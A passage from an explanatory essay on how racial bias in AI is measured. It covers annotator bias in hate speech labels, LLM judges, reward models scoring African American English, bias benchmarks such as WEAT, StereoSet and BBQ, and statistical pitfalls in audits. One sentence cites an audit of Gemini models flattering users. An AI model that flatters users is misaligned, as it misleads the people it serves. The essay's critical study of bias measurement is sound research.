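The experiment shows that changing the instructions can change a tweet's label, but it doesn't show which label is right. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* assumes that the labels given without information about the author were mistakes. But Sap and colleagues note that annotators may also change their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced, and three-quarters of their annotators were white. *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) adds that information about the author can sometimes reinforce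 annotators' implicit biases. Comparing the new labels with those of AAE speakers would be a better test of whether the labels had improved.

### Annotators' experience and beliefs

Another approach is to choose different annotators. In 2016, Waseem recruited feminist and anti-racist activists as expert annotators, and their labels differed from those of paid online workers. The classifier trained on the activists' labels still flagged Black-aligned tweets as sexist almost twice as often as white-aligned ones. Davidson and colleagues conclude that activists may have similar biases to other annotators. The narrow choice of tweets may also contribute to the disparity, since most of the sexist tweets in the collection Waseem drew on were about an Australian television show.

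*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) measured annotators' beliefs directly. In the first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts and answered questions about politics, free speech and race. One scale measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on it rated anti-Black posts as much less racist (a correlation of −0.57) and posts in African American English as slightly more racist (0.09).

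The abstract presents these findings together, but they differ greatly in size. Annotators' racist beliefs accounted for about 33 percent of the variation in ratings of anti-Black posts but less than 1 percent in ratings of AAE posts. These beliefs had no significant association with how offensive annotators found the AAE posts. Black and white annotators also didn't differ significantly in their ratings of the AAE posts, so recruiting more Black annotators might not have changed the labels. But the study used only five AAE posts, so it could easily have missed differences that would appear with others.

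In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. Conservative annotators rated AAE posts as more offensive and more racist, but these posts could also contain swearing. In the first study, conservatives had also rated swearing in posts without AAE as more offensive. The ratings in the second study could therefore reflect a reaction to the dialect, the swearing, or both.

Sap and colleagues also compared the ratings with Perspective's scores. On anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high in racist beliefs and at 0.17 with the ratings of people who scored low. The difference, which fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.056), could mean that Perspective had learned the views of the first group, though neither group's ratings matched its scores closely.

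### What a majority vote removes

Most datasets turn several annotators' answers into one label by majority vote. Suppose four of six annotators call a tweet offensive. The final label is "offensive" whether the other two disagreed because the tweet is ambiguous or because only they know the dialect.

The choice of whose judgments to use as labels can change the result of an audit. For example, a filter might flag 40 of 100 AAE tweets. If, by majority vote, 38 of these are offensive and none of the other 60 are, the false positive rate is 2/62, or 3 percent. But the AAE speakers among the annotators might consider only 15 of the 40 offensive, and none of the rest, which gives a rate of 25/85, or 29 percent. To report both rates, an auditor needs the annotators' individual answers as well as the majority labels.

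Sap and colleagues call majority labels inadequate and recommend that researchers report annotators' attitudes and model the spread of opinion. But a platform deciding whether to remove a post still has to choose whose opinions count. Few people would want to give equal weight to annotators who see nothing racist in anti-Black posts because they deny that racism exists. The case for giving AAE speakers' judgments more weight on AAE posts is different, because they are more likely to know what the words mean.

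### Using classifiers to measure racism

The same labels also affect social science, where researchers use classifiers to count how often racism appears in large collections of text. Kathirgamalingam, Lind and Boomgaarden (2025) reviewed 115 such studies in *Measuring racism and related concepts using computational text-as-data approaches*. They found that the studies set out to measure many different concepts, drew mostly on social media posts, especially Twitter posts, and usually relied on supervised classifiers, which learn from labeled examples. They also sorted the methods into four common sequences of steps, the most frequent of which accounts for 60.8 percent of use, according to Kathirgamalingam's poster on the review.

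The review warns that these methods can oversimplify sensitive concepts and raises concerns about validity. For example, in two of the five collections behind the classifiers that Davidson and colleagues tested, most tweets labeled racist were anti-Muslim, and few contained anti-Black slurs. Classifiers trained on those two collections labeled at most 0.3 percent of tweets racist in either group. A researcher who used one of them to track "racism" on Twitter could miss most anti-Black racism, even if the annotators had labeled every tweet correctly.

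### LLMs as judges

Researchers increasingly use LLMs to assign the labels. This is inexpensive, but it adds another possible source of bias, because the LLM may encode the same stereotypes that the test is meant to detect.

In *Analysis Of Linguistic Stereotypes in Single and Multi-Agent Generative AI Architectures*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) gave three models 15 pairs of sentences in Standard American English (SAE) and African American English (AAE). The models suggested adjectives, jobs and names for the writer, and decided whether to trust the writer. A separate LLM scored each answer for bias from 1 to 10. For Claude Haiku 4.5, answers about SAE writers averaged 4.21 and answers about AAE writers averaged 6.24. This gap of 2.03 fell to 0.38 when one copy of the model criticized the first answer and another revised it.

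The score gap combines two things:

gap in scores = gap in the answers + gap in how the judge treats the same answer

A judge that considers "janitor" a reasonable guess for an AAE writer will give that answer a low bias score, which hides the stereotype. A judge that expects bias whenever it recognizes AAE may give a high score to an answer that contains no stereotype. Researchers could measure the judge's effect on the scores by attaching identical answers to the SAE and AAE sentences, since any difference in scores would then come from the judge.

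Some of the answers can be counted without a judge. Given a choice between software engineer and janitor, Claude Haiku chose janitor for 14 of the 15 AAE sentences and eight of the 15 SAE ones. This supports the finding of bias before the revision step. Average scores can conceal such differences. Another model, Phi-4 Mini, described eight of the SAE writers and four of the AAE writers as trustworthy, yet its average bias scores differed by only 0.25.

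The improvement from revision is harder to interpret. If the critic and the judge use similar criteria for bias, revision could remove only the kinds of bias that the judge detects. Ullasci and colleagues warn that the judge may reproduce stereotypes, and they plan to add human evaluation.

### Reward models

Judgments also shape LLMs through the reward models that score their answers during training. A bias in these scores can affect everything an LLM writes.

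*Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. A model was right if it scored the preferred answer higher. The researchers then used grammar and spelling rules to convert the prompts and answers into AAE. All 17 models became less accurate, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12. In one case, a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model scored a refusal higher when the question was in SAE, but scored an answer that revealed the PIN higher when the question was in AAE.

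"Accuracy" here again means agreement with existing labels, some of which came from pairing a strong model's output with a weak model's rather than from people. The researchers assumed that the preferred answer stayed the same after translation and didn't ask AAE speakers to choose again. The PIN example depends little on this assumption, since revealing the PIN is wrong in any dialect. But for prompts about tone or helpfulness, AAE speakers might have preferred a different answer.

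The source of the AAE text mattered even more when the researchers compared scores for the same content in both dialects. With the rule-based translations, all 17 models scored SAE higher, but AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of one of the translation methods at only 3.01 out of 5. With text by human writers, six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. Most of the human-written pairs were the 2,019 tweets and translations that Harvey and colleagues criticized, and the models scored them without the prompt that reward models normally use. So neither test is conclusive, but the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower rests mainly on the rule-based text.

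The reward models also preferred SAE answers to AAE prompts, again in rule-based text. *Rejected Dialects* treats this as a representational harm because it pushes conversations toward the language of white Americans. Whether AAE speakers want a chatbot to answer them in AAE is a separate question, which they are best placed to answer.

### Asking the people affected

Researchers have seldom asked whose judgments supply the labels. Field and colleagues conclude that people from historically marginalized groups are nearly absent from NLP research, both as researchers and as people whom researchers consult. They cite figures from 2019 showing that Black students received fewer than 4 percent of the US computer science doctorates awarded to citizens and permanent residents. They illustrate the danger with abusive language detection, where filters meant to protect Black users can end up censoring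 them.

*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye et al., 2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans about when an LLM should use AAE. For each situation, such as a work assistant or a text message, they could choose always SAE, always AAE, automatic detection, an option to switch, or no preference. Most answers favored SAE or the option to switch. People tended to prefer SAE in formal settings, particularly email, and were more open to automatic detection in text messages.

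These answers complicate the finding about reward models. A test that counted every SAE reply to an AAE prompt as biased would penalize a chatbot for doing what many of these respondents wanted at work, but a chatbot that could only reply in SAE would deny them the choice that many asked for. The respondents came from an online recruitment site and most had attended college, so other AAE speakers may have different preferences.

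Preferences also depend on the medium. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) had AAE speakers evaluate chatbots that used AAE or SAE. Text chatbots that used AAE often did worse than the SAE version, but participants favored spoken chatbots that combined an African American voice with light use of AAE. Unconvincing AAE doesn't appear to fully explain the text chatbots' weaker results. When Sandoval and colleagues gave LLMs real examples to imitate, 228 Black American annotators found the output about as authentic as transcripts of Black Americans' speech, and didn't consider it mocking or offensive.

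Research on generative AI with Black communities is no longer rare. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (2026) analyzes 91 articles from a search for such work. But the number of studies is a poor measure of how much influence the participants had. Field and colleagues cite a warning about "participation-washing," in which organizations use consultation to make a project look inclusive without giving participants real power over it. In one project they describe, researchers developing a chatbot about heart failure for Black and Hispanic patients consulted doctors and other healthcare providers but left discussions with patients for later.

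Even a careful survey gives participants limited control. Sandoval and colleagues' respondents chose from five answers that the researchers had written, and they had no say in whether a company would build the product. In an audit of a content filter, AAE speakers could label the tweets and also help decide which tweets to include, what counts as offensive, and whether wrongly removing a post is worse than leaving an abusive one up.

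## Do bias benchmarks measure what they claim to?

Bias benchmark developers decide which answers count as biased, which is the same kind of judgment annotators make. Other researchers and companies then reuse the benchmark's items and scoring rule on each new model. This makes models easy to compare, but a flaw in the benchmark affects every model's score.

### Distances between words

The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan introduced in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), set the pattern for many later measures. Where the psychology experiment timed people, WEAT measures the similarity between words, using the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers. For each name *w*, the test computes

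*s*(*w*) = average similarity to pleasant words − average similarity to unpleasant words

The effect size compares the two groups of names:

*d* = (average *s* of white names − average *s* of Black names) / standard deviation of *s* across all the names

The table gives invented values for four names.

| Name | Similarity to pleasant words | Similarity to unpleasant words | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
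| Emily | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Greg | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Lakisha | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Jamal | 0.18 | 0.20 | −0.02 |

The white names average 0.08 and the Black names average 0. The standard deviation is about 0.045, so *d* is about 1.8, close to its maximum of 2. Lakisha is slightly closer to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones, so a large effect size doesn't mean that the embeddings link Black names with unpleasant words. It also doesn't show how large the differences are. Dividing every *s* by 10 would leave *d* at 1.8, because the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a proof from 2019 that WEAT systematically overestimates bias.

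Caliskan and colleagues used WEAT to show that ordinary text carries human associations. Later researchers treated it as a way to predict how systems built on the embeddings would behave. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested whether WEAT could predict this behavior. They raised or lowered the bias in embeddings, built a coreference system or hate speech filter on each version, and compared the WEAT score with the system's gap in performance between groups.

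Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation held in every condition. The clearest one was in English coreference, where the correlation was moderate and positive for one type of embedding and absent for another. For English hate speech, the correlation with one measure of performance was positive or negative depending on how the researchers altered the embeddings.

These experiments covered gender and, in Spanish, migrants, but not race. The researchers had to build their own WEAT test for bias against migrants, and it also had a familiar problem with names. To represent migrants, they used names that people in an earlier study had ranked as lower class, because class is closely correlated with being a migrant.

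A later re-analysis, *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024), suggests that part of the problem was a mismatch between tests. When WEAT used words taken from the application tests, its scores had moderate to high correlations with bias in coreference, but still little or none with bias in hate speech detection. This makes sense because a coreference system that links "she" to "nurse" relies directly on the association between those words, while a hate speech filter also learns from labels. A racial WEAT score is therefore decent evidence about the text the embeddings were trained on, but weak evidence about how an application will behave.

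### How StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ work

Three benchmarks published between 2020 and 2022 use whole sentences instead of single words. The examples below are invented to show each format.

StereoSet gives a model a sentence with a blank or a short context, and three options for completing it. For "The Black student was very ___," the options might be "athletic," "studious" and "triangular." The nonsense option tests whether the model understands the sentence. The score is the percentage of items on which the model gives the stereotyped option a higher probability than the counter-stereotyped one, so 50 percent means no overall preference.

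CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, such as "The Black man stole the car" and "The white man stole the car." It measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotypical sentence, with 50 percent as the ideal. The original scoring rule compares the probabilities of only the words the two sentences share. Otherwise, one sentence could score higher because "white" is a more common word than "Black."

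BBQ consists of multiple-choice questions. An item might describe a Black man and a white man waiting outside a bank, then ask which of them was planning to rob it. The options are the Black man, the white man and "can't be determined." The last option is correct in the ambiguous version of the item, while the other version includes an extra sentence that reveals the answer.

BBQ has both an accuracy score and a bias score. For ambiguous questions, the bias score is

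bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2*b*/*m* − 1)

where *m* is the number of answers that name a person and *b* is the number of those that fit the stereotype. Suppose a model answers "can't be determined" to 990 of 1,000 questions and names someone in the other 10, following the stereotype in nine. Its accuracy is 0.99 and its bias score is 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. The score is close to zero even though nine of its ten guesses were stereotypical, because it rarely guessed.

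StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure the probability a model assigns to text, whereas BBQ measures how it answers questions. A model could assign a high probability to a stereotyped sentence because such sentences are common in its training text, but still answer questions without using the stereotype.

### Items that don't test a stereotype

In 2021, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues audited StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and two gender benchmarks. *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* (Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues, 2024) reports that the audit found poor definitions, logical failures and sentences that mention a characteristic people would normally leave out. According to *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026), the audit's main lesson is that many items do not clearly express a stereotype.

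A sentence from Kohankhaki and colleagues' own tests shows how such flaws arise. They added racial labels to occupation definitions from an existing dataset, which produced sentences such as "A Black cartoonist is a person who specializes in drawing cartoons or comics." This sentence contains no stereotype, so it's unclear what a different reaction to it would mean. It is also a strange definition because it never explains the word "Black." The strangeness may vary by group, because American writers mention race more often when a person isn't white, a pattern linguists call markedness.

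Kohankhaki and colleagues trained 11 language models to classify sentiment, then tested them on three sets of templates with labels for six racial groups. In one set, most models misclassified positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when the label was "White" than on average across the groups. Text labeled African American often had a similar problem. The average gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of this error ranged from 2.0 percentage points in Llama-3-8B to 20.7 in Llama-2-13B.

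Kohankhaki and colleagues think markedness explains these results better than a bias against white people does, since "White president" is an unusual phrase even though most American presidents have been white. They did not test this directly, and some of the sentences suggest another explanation. For example, one template praises a "splendid show" of a group's heritage, and a model could reasonably score the white version as less positive because white nationalists talk about white heritage. Adding a version with no racial label would show whether "White" lowers the score or the other labels raise it.

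### Changing the question without changing the stereotype

Even with better items, researchers would still have to choose how to ask the question. In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) presented the same 200 statements about stereotypes to eight LLMs in many different ways.

The researchers first asked models whether they agreed with each statement, using five wordings of the same question. The answer changed at least once for 17.1 percent of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some answers would have changed even with identical wording. In a smaller set, 10.5 percent of answers changed across three wordings, compared with 6.3 percent when the researchers repeated the identical question three times, so wording added about 4 percentage points. The share of stereotyped answers from a single model still varied by 5 to 14 percentage points between wordings, enough to make the model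 look noticeably better or worse.

The researchers then rewrote the statements in four formats, three of them modeled on StereoSet, CrowS-Pairs and BBQ. In nine of the 28 pairs of models, which model looked less biased depended on the format. For five of these nine pairs, the reversal was too large to be explained by which statements were sampled.

When models had to choose an answer and explain it, the two conflicted in 34.2 percent of responses. In nearly all of these conflicts, the choice matched the stereotype but the explanation didn't endorse it. This can happen when a forced-choice question is about which sentence is more likely, because a model can pick the stereotyped sentence while explaining that it is a stereotype. Three LLMs judged the explanations, and on a set of difficult cases their majority verdict matched human labels only 75.9 percent of the time. The exact rate of conflict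 is therefore uncertain, but such conflicts are probably too common to ignore.

Gan and colleagues also estimated that an audit with a single prompt template would typically differ from the average over 360 templates by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for an audit that spread the same number of questions across the templates. This is a good argument for varying the prompt. But the average isn't a model's true level of bias, since it includes templates that tell the model to answer as a military expert or to sound indignant. An auditor who knows how people will use the system has a better reason to choose some templates over others.

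The results combine many kinds of bias. Only 20 of the 200 statements concern ethnicity alone, and another 40 combine it with gender or social class, so the figures for race could be larger or smaller than the overall figures.

### Asking about one group or two

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) reports results for race. The researchers converted existing benchmarks into two forms. In the separate form, a model answers yes or no to a question about one group, such as whether a Black patient should get a kidney, then answers the same question about a white patient. In the comparative form, it must choose between the two patients.

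Their measure is the parity gap, the share of answers that favor one side minus the share that favor the other. In a forced choice, a gap of 0.24 means the model picks one side 62 percent of the time and the other 38 percent. The table shows the average absolute gap for race across ten open models, calculated from the published results.

| Benchmark and question | Separate | Comparative | Comparative, without step-by-step reasoning |
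|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: is this sentence odd? | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| RedditBias: is this sentence odd? | 0.07 | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| BBQ: ambiguous questions | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should get a benefit? | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| DecodingTrust: who wrote this toxic sentence? | 0.66 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that comparing groups reveals hidden discrimination. Their race results fit this conclusion in four of the five tasks, but in the toxic-sentence task, the gap was larger when they asked about each group separately.

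"Discrimination" is also too broad a word for what these gaps measure. The models tended to favor Black people for benefits and to attribute toxic sentences to white people. On StereoSet and RedditBias, they had to pick the more unusual sentence. A model may pick the sentence that contradicts a stereotype because it has learned that the stereotype is widespread, whether or not it would use the stereotype in a decision.

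Asking a model about each patient separately can hide a preference, because a model that answers yes for both shows no gap. Asking it to choose between patients can exaggerate a preference, because a model with a very slight one may pick the same group every time. As with résumés and tweets, an auditor should use the form that matches the system's job. If a hospital asks an LLM to rank patients, for example, that is the comparative form.

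Reasoning step by step widened the comparative gap in all five tasks. Marcuzzi and colleagues argue that reasoning helps a model justify its preference. The answer format could also explain part of the increase. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, so a model that always answered "A" would get a gap of zero. If models default to one letter more often when they answer immediately, the smaller gaps without reasoning don't show that those answers were fairer.

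Among 12 models, larger ones tended to have larger comparative gaps for race on StereoSet, RedditBias and DiscrimEvalGen, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.84. The trend was not statistically significant on BBQ or in the toxic-sentence task.

### Translating the items

Auditors often translate an English benchmark to test a model in another language. Kumar examined how this affects the scores of ten open models in eight languages. The 362 English items came mostly from StereoSet and BBQ, and 82 concerned race or ethnicity. Each score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference between the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped options.

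The average was 0.536 in English, 0.528 in Spanish and 0.506 in Hindi. Rewording the English items typically changed a model's average by 0.008. The drop from English to Spanish was about the same as that, while the drop from English to Hindi was much larger, at 0.030. In Swahili, the models preferred the stereotyped option on 51 percent of items, compared with 63 percent in English.

An average can be close to 0.5 even if the individual scores aren't, so it doesn't show that the models are fairer in Hindi or Swahili. Suppose four items score 0.7, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.6 in English, for an average of 0.65, and their translations score 0.8, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3. The translated average is 0.5, but the model has a clear preference on every item. Similarly, Kumar found that individual scores in most of the other languages were about as far from 0.5 as in English. An item's English score correlated at only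 0.23 with the score of its translation.

Bad translation explains some cases. The translation software turned the name Ebony into the word for the wood, and "African American" into "African." But when Kumar kept only the translations that an LLM judged fully faithful, the average fall beyond the effect of rewording was nearly the same (0.018 rather than 0.020). Another possibility is that American stereotypes are less common in text written in other languages. A model could then get a low score on a translated American benchmark even if it has learned local stereotypes that the benchmark doesn't include.

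In Kumar's English results, items' original scores correlated at only 0.48 with their scores after machine translation into another language and back. The translation may have slightly changed the meaning of some items, but the low correlation is still a reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a few items.

Simple coding mistakes can also change the result. In a widely used copy of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotypical option, and a researcher could easily assume the opposite. When Kumar deliberately introduced such labeling errors, the code ran without warning and the models appeared to have almost no bias. The English average fell to 0.49, and none of the differences between languages was reliable.

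### Asking a model to sort words

Developers train LLMs to reject openly racist statements, so some researchers have returned to psychology for less direct tests. In the word association test of Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, a model receives a list of words and writes one of two labels after each. For race, the labels can be "black" and "white," and the list can mix pleasant and unpleasant words. The score is

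bias = *B*<sub>unpleasant</sub>/*B* + *W*<sub>pleasant</sub>/*W* − 1

where *B* and *W* are the numbers of words labeled "black" and "white," and the subscripts count the unpleasant or pleasant words among them. If a model labels eight words "black," seven of them unpleasant, and eight words "white," seven of them pleasant, its score is 7/8 + 7/8 − 1 = 0.75. Random labels would average about zero.

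*Could you be wrong* (2025) summarizes the study's published version (2025) as finding that most current LLMs passed explicit tests of bias but still made biased associations. This is good evidence that a model can pass an explicit test and still make such associations, but it is less clear what they reveal about the model's behavior, for three reasons.

The words "black" and "white" can refer to colors as well as race, which makes them ambiguous in a bias test. English has many expressions, such as "black mark" and "blackmail," in which "black" suggests something bad without referring to race. Bai and colleagues took some of their tests from a library of psychology experiments and replaced pictures of Black and white faces, which don't have this ambiguity, with these two words. Comparing the results with those for "African American" and "European American" would help separate the two meanings.

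The test also turns small preferences into large scores. Suppose a model gives "black" a probability of 51 percent after each unpleasant word and 49 percent after each pleasant one. If it always writes the more likely label, it gets the maximum score of 1, the same as a model whose probabilities are 99 and 1 percent.

Finally, the model may treat the task as a puzzle. The prompt contains two labels and two obvious kinds of word, and the training data probably included descriptions of the psychology test. The model could complete the expected pattern without any tendency to treat people differently. *Could you be wrong* gives an example in which ChatGPT, asked whether it could be wrong, immediately pointed out the bias in its own pairings, so it had the information it needed to object but didn't use it until asked.

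Letting a model reason before it answers can have a similar effect. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning reduced measured bias by up to 91 percent in some settings, though the effect varied between models and kinds of bias. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that reasoning increased the gap when models compared groups. The studies used different tasks, so both results may be right, but we can't conclude from them that reasoning makes models less biased in general. An auditor should test a model with the same reasoning settings that its users will have.

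A word pairing matters in practice if it predicts how the model treats people. The history of WEAT suggests that this is more likely when the task depends on the same associations, such as naming the characters in a crime story. Bai and colleagues also had models make decisions about people. According to Marcuzzi and colleagues, these decisions showed more bias when the model compared people than when it judged them one at a time. Such decisions are better evidence of practical harm than word pairs, although models may still behave differently when they consider a full application.

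### Whether the benchmarks agree

If several benchmarks measure the same racial bias, they should rank models in roughly the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* by running 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. They dropped eight that gave unreliable rankings or barely separated the models, then compared the rankings on the remaining 48.

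Models' scores on benchmarks of the same capability, such as reasoning, were usually correlated. Scores on bias benchmarks often weren't, and some pairs of benchmarks had correlations near or below zero. A model that looked relatively unbiased on one could therefore look relatively biased on another.

Desai and colleagues' most important result for research on race comes from benchmarks that score race and gender separately. If these scores measure what their names suggest, BBQ's race score should agree more with another benchmark's race score than with BBQ's own gender score. But scores for different groups within one benchmark agreed far more than scores for the same group in different benchmarks, with average correlations differing by 0.72. The scores apparently depended much more on the design of the benchmark than on whether they were about race.

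Individual bias benchmarks may measure something other than bias. BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15. This held for models released both before and after October 2024. BBQ's questions help explain the pattern. A model that picks the Black man as the bank robber may be following a stereotype, or it may have failed to detect that the passage doesn't contain the answer.

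In one DecodingTrust test, a model predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year from details such as race, gender, age and education. The benchmark counts any difference between groups' predicted incomes as unfair. A model with more knowledge of income inequality may predict larger differences and so get a worse score, which is an example of the conflict between accuracy and equal treatment described earlier. Desai and colleagues found that this test correlated more strongly with knowledge benchmarks than with bias benchmarks, and that the correlation with knowledge was negative.

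Weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove that they are bad, because racial bias includes stereotyping, worse service and unequal decisions, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that they didn't separate reasoning from general ability, so better models may do well on BBQ and on reasoning tests for the same reasons. But if bias has many forms, a company that reports one benchmark has tested only a small part of it.

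### What a near-perfect BBQ score shows

Companies often report no more about bias than a model's accuracy on BBQ. Desai and colleagues list which of their benchmarks appeared in the documentation for 11 major models released between April 2025 and March 2026. Companies reported BBQ accuracy for three of them. It was the only bias benchmark for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. The documentation for the other eight, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 Beta, included none of the study's bias benchmarks.

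BBQ covers age, gender, nationality, religion and other characteristics as well as race, so an overall score can hide errors on the race questions. If a tenth of the questions concern race, a model that answers 90 percent of those and all the others correctly has an overall accuracy of 99 percent.

Even a near-perfect score on the race questions shows only that the model can answer from the passage when the passage contains the answer, and that it chooses "can't be determined" when the passage doesn't. This is useful, because a chatbot that accused people of crimes based on their race would be harmful. But many practical tasks, such as ranking ten job applicants, don't give the model the option of not answering. An applicant's name or dialect is also a much less obvious signal of race than the words "Black man."

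BBQ results can depend heavily on whether a model is offered a neutral answer. Marcuzzi and colleagues found that one version of DeepSeek-R1 chose the neutral answer to ambiguous questions about gender 99.5 percent of the time when it was available. When they removed it, the model chose the stereotyped answer about 62 percent of the time. For race, the figure was about 55 percent, closer to an even split. A developer could make its BBQ results more informative by publishing the race scores separately, reporting the bias score alongside accuracy, and repeating the ambiguous questions without the neutral option.

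## How much of a reported result could be chance or selective reporting?

Even when a benchmark or audit measures the right thing, its result depends partly on chance. Collecting thousands or even millions of responses from an LLM doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because researchers often get them by showing the model the same few names, texts or cases many times. The results may not hold for other names, texts or cases.

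### Why 4,000 responses can be worth 191

Suppose an auditor picks four Black names and four white names and collects 1,000 résumé scores for each name, or 4,000 per group. Scores for the same name tend to be similar, because anything else the name suggests, such as age or class, affects all 1,000 scores. Suppose also that only 2% of the variation in a group's scores comes from differences between its names, which is an intraclass correlation (*ρ*) of 0.02.

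The design effect, which *GYROval* (2026) credits to the survey statistician Kish, measures how much information this similarity costs:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m*, the number of responses per name, is 1,000, so the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.02 = 20.98. Each group's 4,000 responses therefore carry about as much information as 4,000 / 20.98 ≈ 191 independent ones.

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and Black names average 1 point lower. An auditor who treats every response as independent will report a margin of error of about 0.4 points and conclude that the gap is real. Accounting for the design effect raises the margin to about 2 points, so the choice of names could easily explain the gap.

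| Names per group | Responses per name | Total responses | Equivalent independent responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 191 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 40,000 | 199 |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 1,342 |

Adding new names therefore helps far more than repeating the same ones. Even the 2-point margin is probably too small, because four names give a poor estimate of how much results vary from name to name. *GYROval* cites a common guideline that the usual statistical corrections need at least about 50 clusters, which here would mean 50 names.

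When developers write many benchmark items from a few templates, results for items from the same template tend to be correlated, so the benchmark carries less information than its size suggests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, only about 29 percent of that information remains. In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of how readily Google's Gemini models flatter users, 8,830 responses came from 350 prompts and were worth about 1,716 independent ones, so the published margins of error should have been about 2.3 times as wide.

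In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, the 6,600 responses about race came from five scenarios. The researchers ran each version of a scenario 30 times per model and language, using ten sets of opening and closing words three times each. They set the temperature to 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers, so the three repeats should have been nearly identical. With three repeats (*m* = 3) and a correlation between them (*ρ*) close to 1, the design effect is about 3, so the 30 runs provide about as much information as ten independent runs.

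### One unusual name

In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) found an apparent group effect that a single name may have produced. They had LLMs rate patients' pain from 0 to 10 and choose a treatment, changing only the patient's race and sex or a name that signaled them. Google's gemma3 rated every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's.

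Because the study used two names per group, Young and Matthews could check the results for each name separately. The average gap was 0.133 points when the white man was called Greg Baker and 0.010 when he was called Todd Walsh. If they had used only Greg Baker, they might have reported that the model took everyone else's pain more seriously. They did not formally test the difference between the two names, so that difference may also be due to chance.

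Reusing the same medical cases for every race causes less trouble than reusing names, because a severe case raises every group's ratings equally. But the racial gap can vary between cases, so the number of cases matters, and this part of the study had only six. Even if all six gaps pointed in the same direction, that would happen by chance 2 times in 64, or 3.1 percent of the time. No result from six cases could therefore meet a significance threshold stricter than 3.1 percent.

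Models also change their answers when the prompt stays the same. Ministral-3, one of the models in the study, changed its decision about strong opioids in 16.0 percent of pairs of runs with the same name, and in 18.9 percent when the name changed from a white man's to another group's. An audit that reported only the second figure would greatly overstate the name's effect.

### Running many tests

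Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise less than 5 percent of the time when no real difference exists. If a study runs 36 independent tests and no real differences exist, it will still get 1.8 significant results on average and has an 84 percent chance of getting at least one.

The simplest correction, called Bonferroni, divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests. It makes even one false finding unlikely but misses more real ones. A less strict method, Benjamini–Hochberg, limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false. It sorts the results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and compares the *k*th of *n* with

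0.05 × *k* / *n*

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks results from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and compares each with its own threshold. Every result up to the last one that passes counts as a finding. Suppose five tests give *p*-values of 0.004, 0.018, 0.024, 0.20 and 0.60. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three count. A Bonferroni correction would keep only the first.

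Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used this method on 36 comparisons from hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, and none of the comparisons remained significant. The models rated applications with Black names 0.047 points higher on a five-point scale (95 percent interval 0.002 to 0.092), which would have counted as significant on its own.

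The number of tests to correct for depends on the question. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had *p*-values below 0.05 and none survived correction for the whole set. When they corrected only for the seven comparisons on a single outcome within one model setup, six survived, all with higher pain ratings or more opioid offers for Black patients than for white men. A hospital that had already chosen one of those models could reasonably use the smaller correction, but someone searching all the models for the largest gap needs to correct for the whole set.

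The police-dispatch researchers tested 330 combinations of model, scenario and language, and they do not mention correcting for multiple comparisons when they describe their statistics. If demographic cues had no effect, about 16 of these tests would still be expected to come out significant by chance at the 5% level.

### When most models lean the same way

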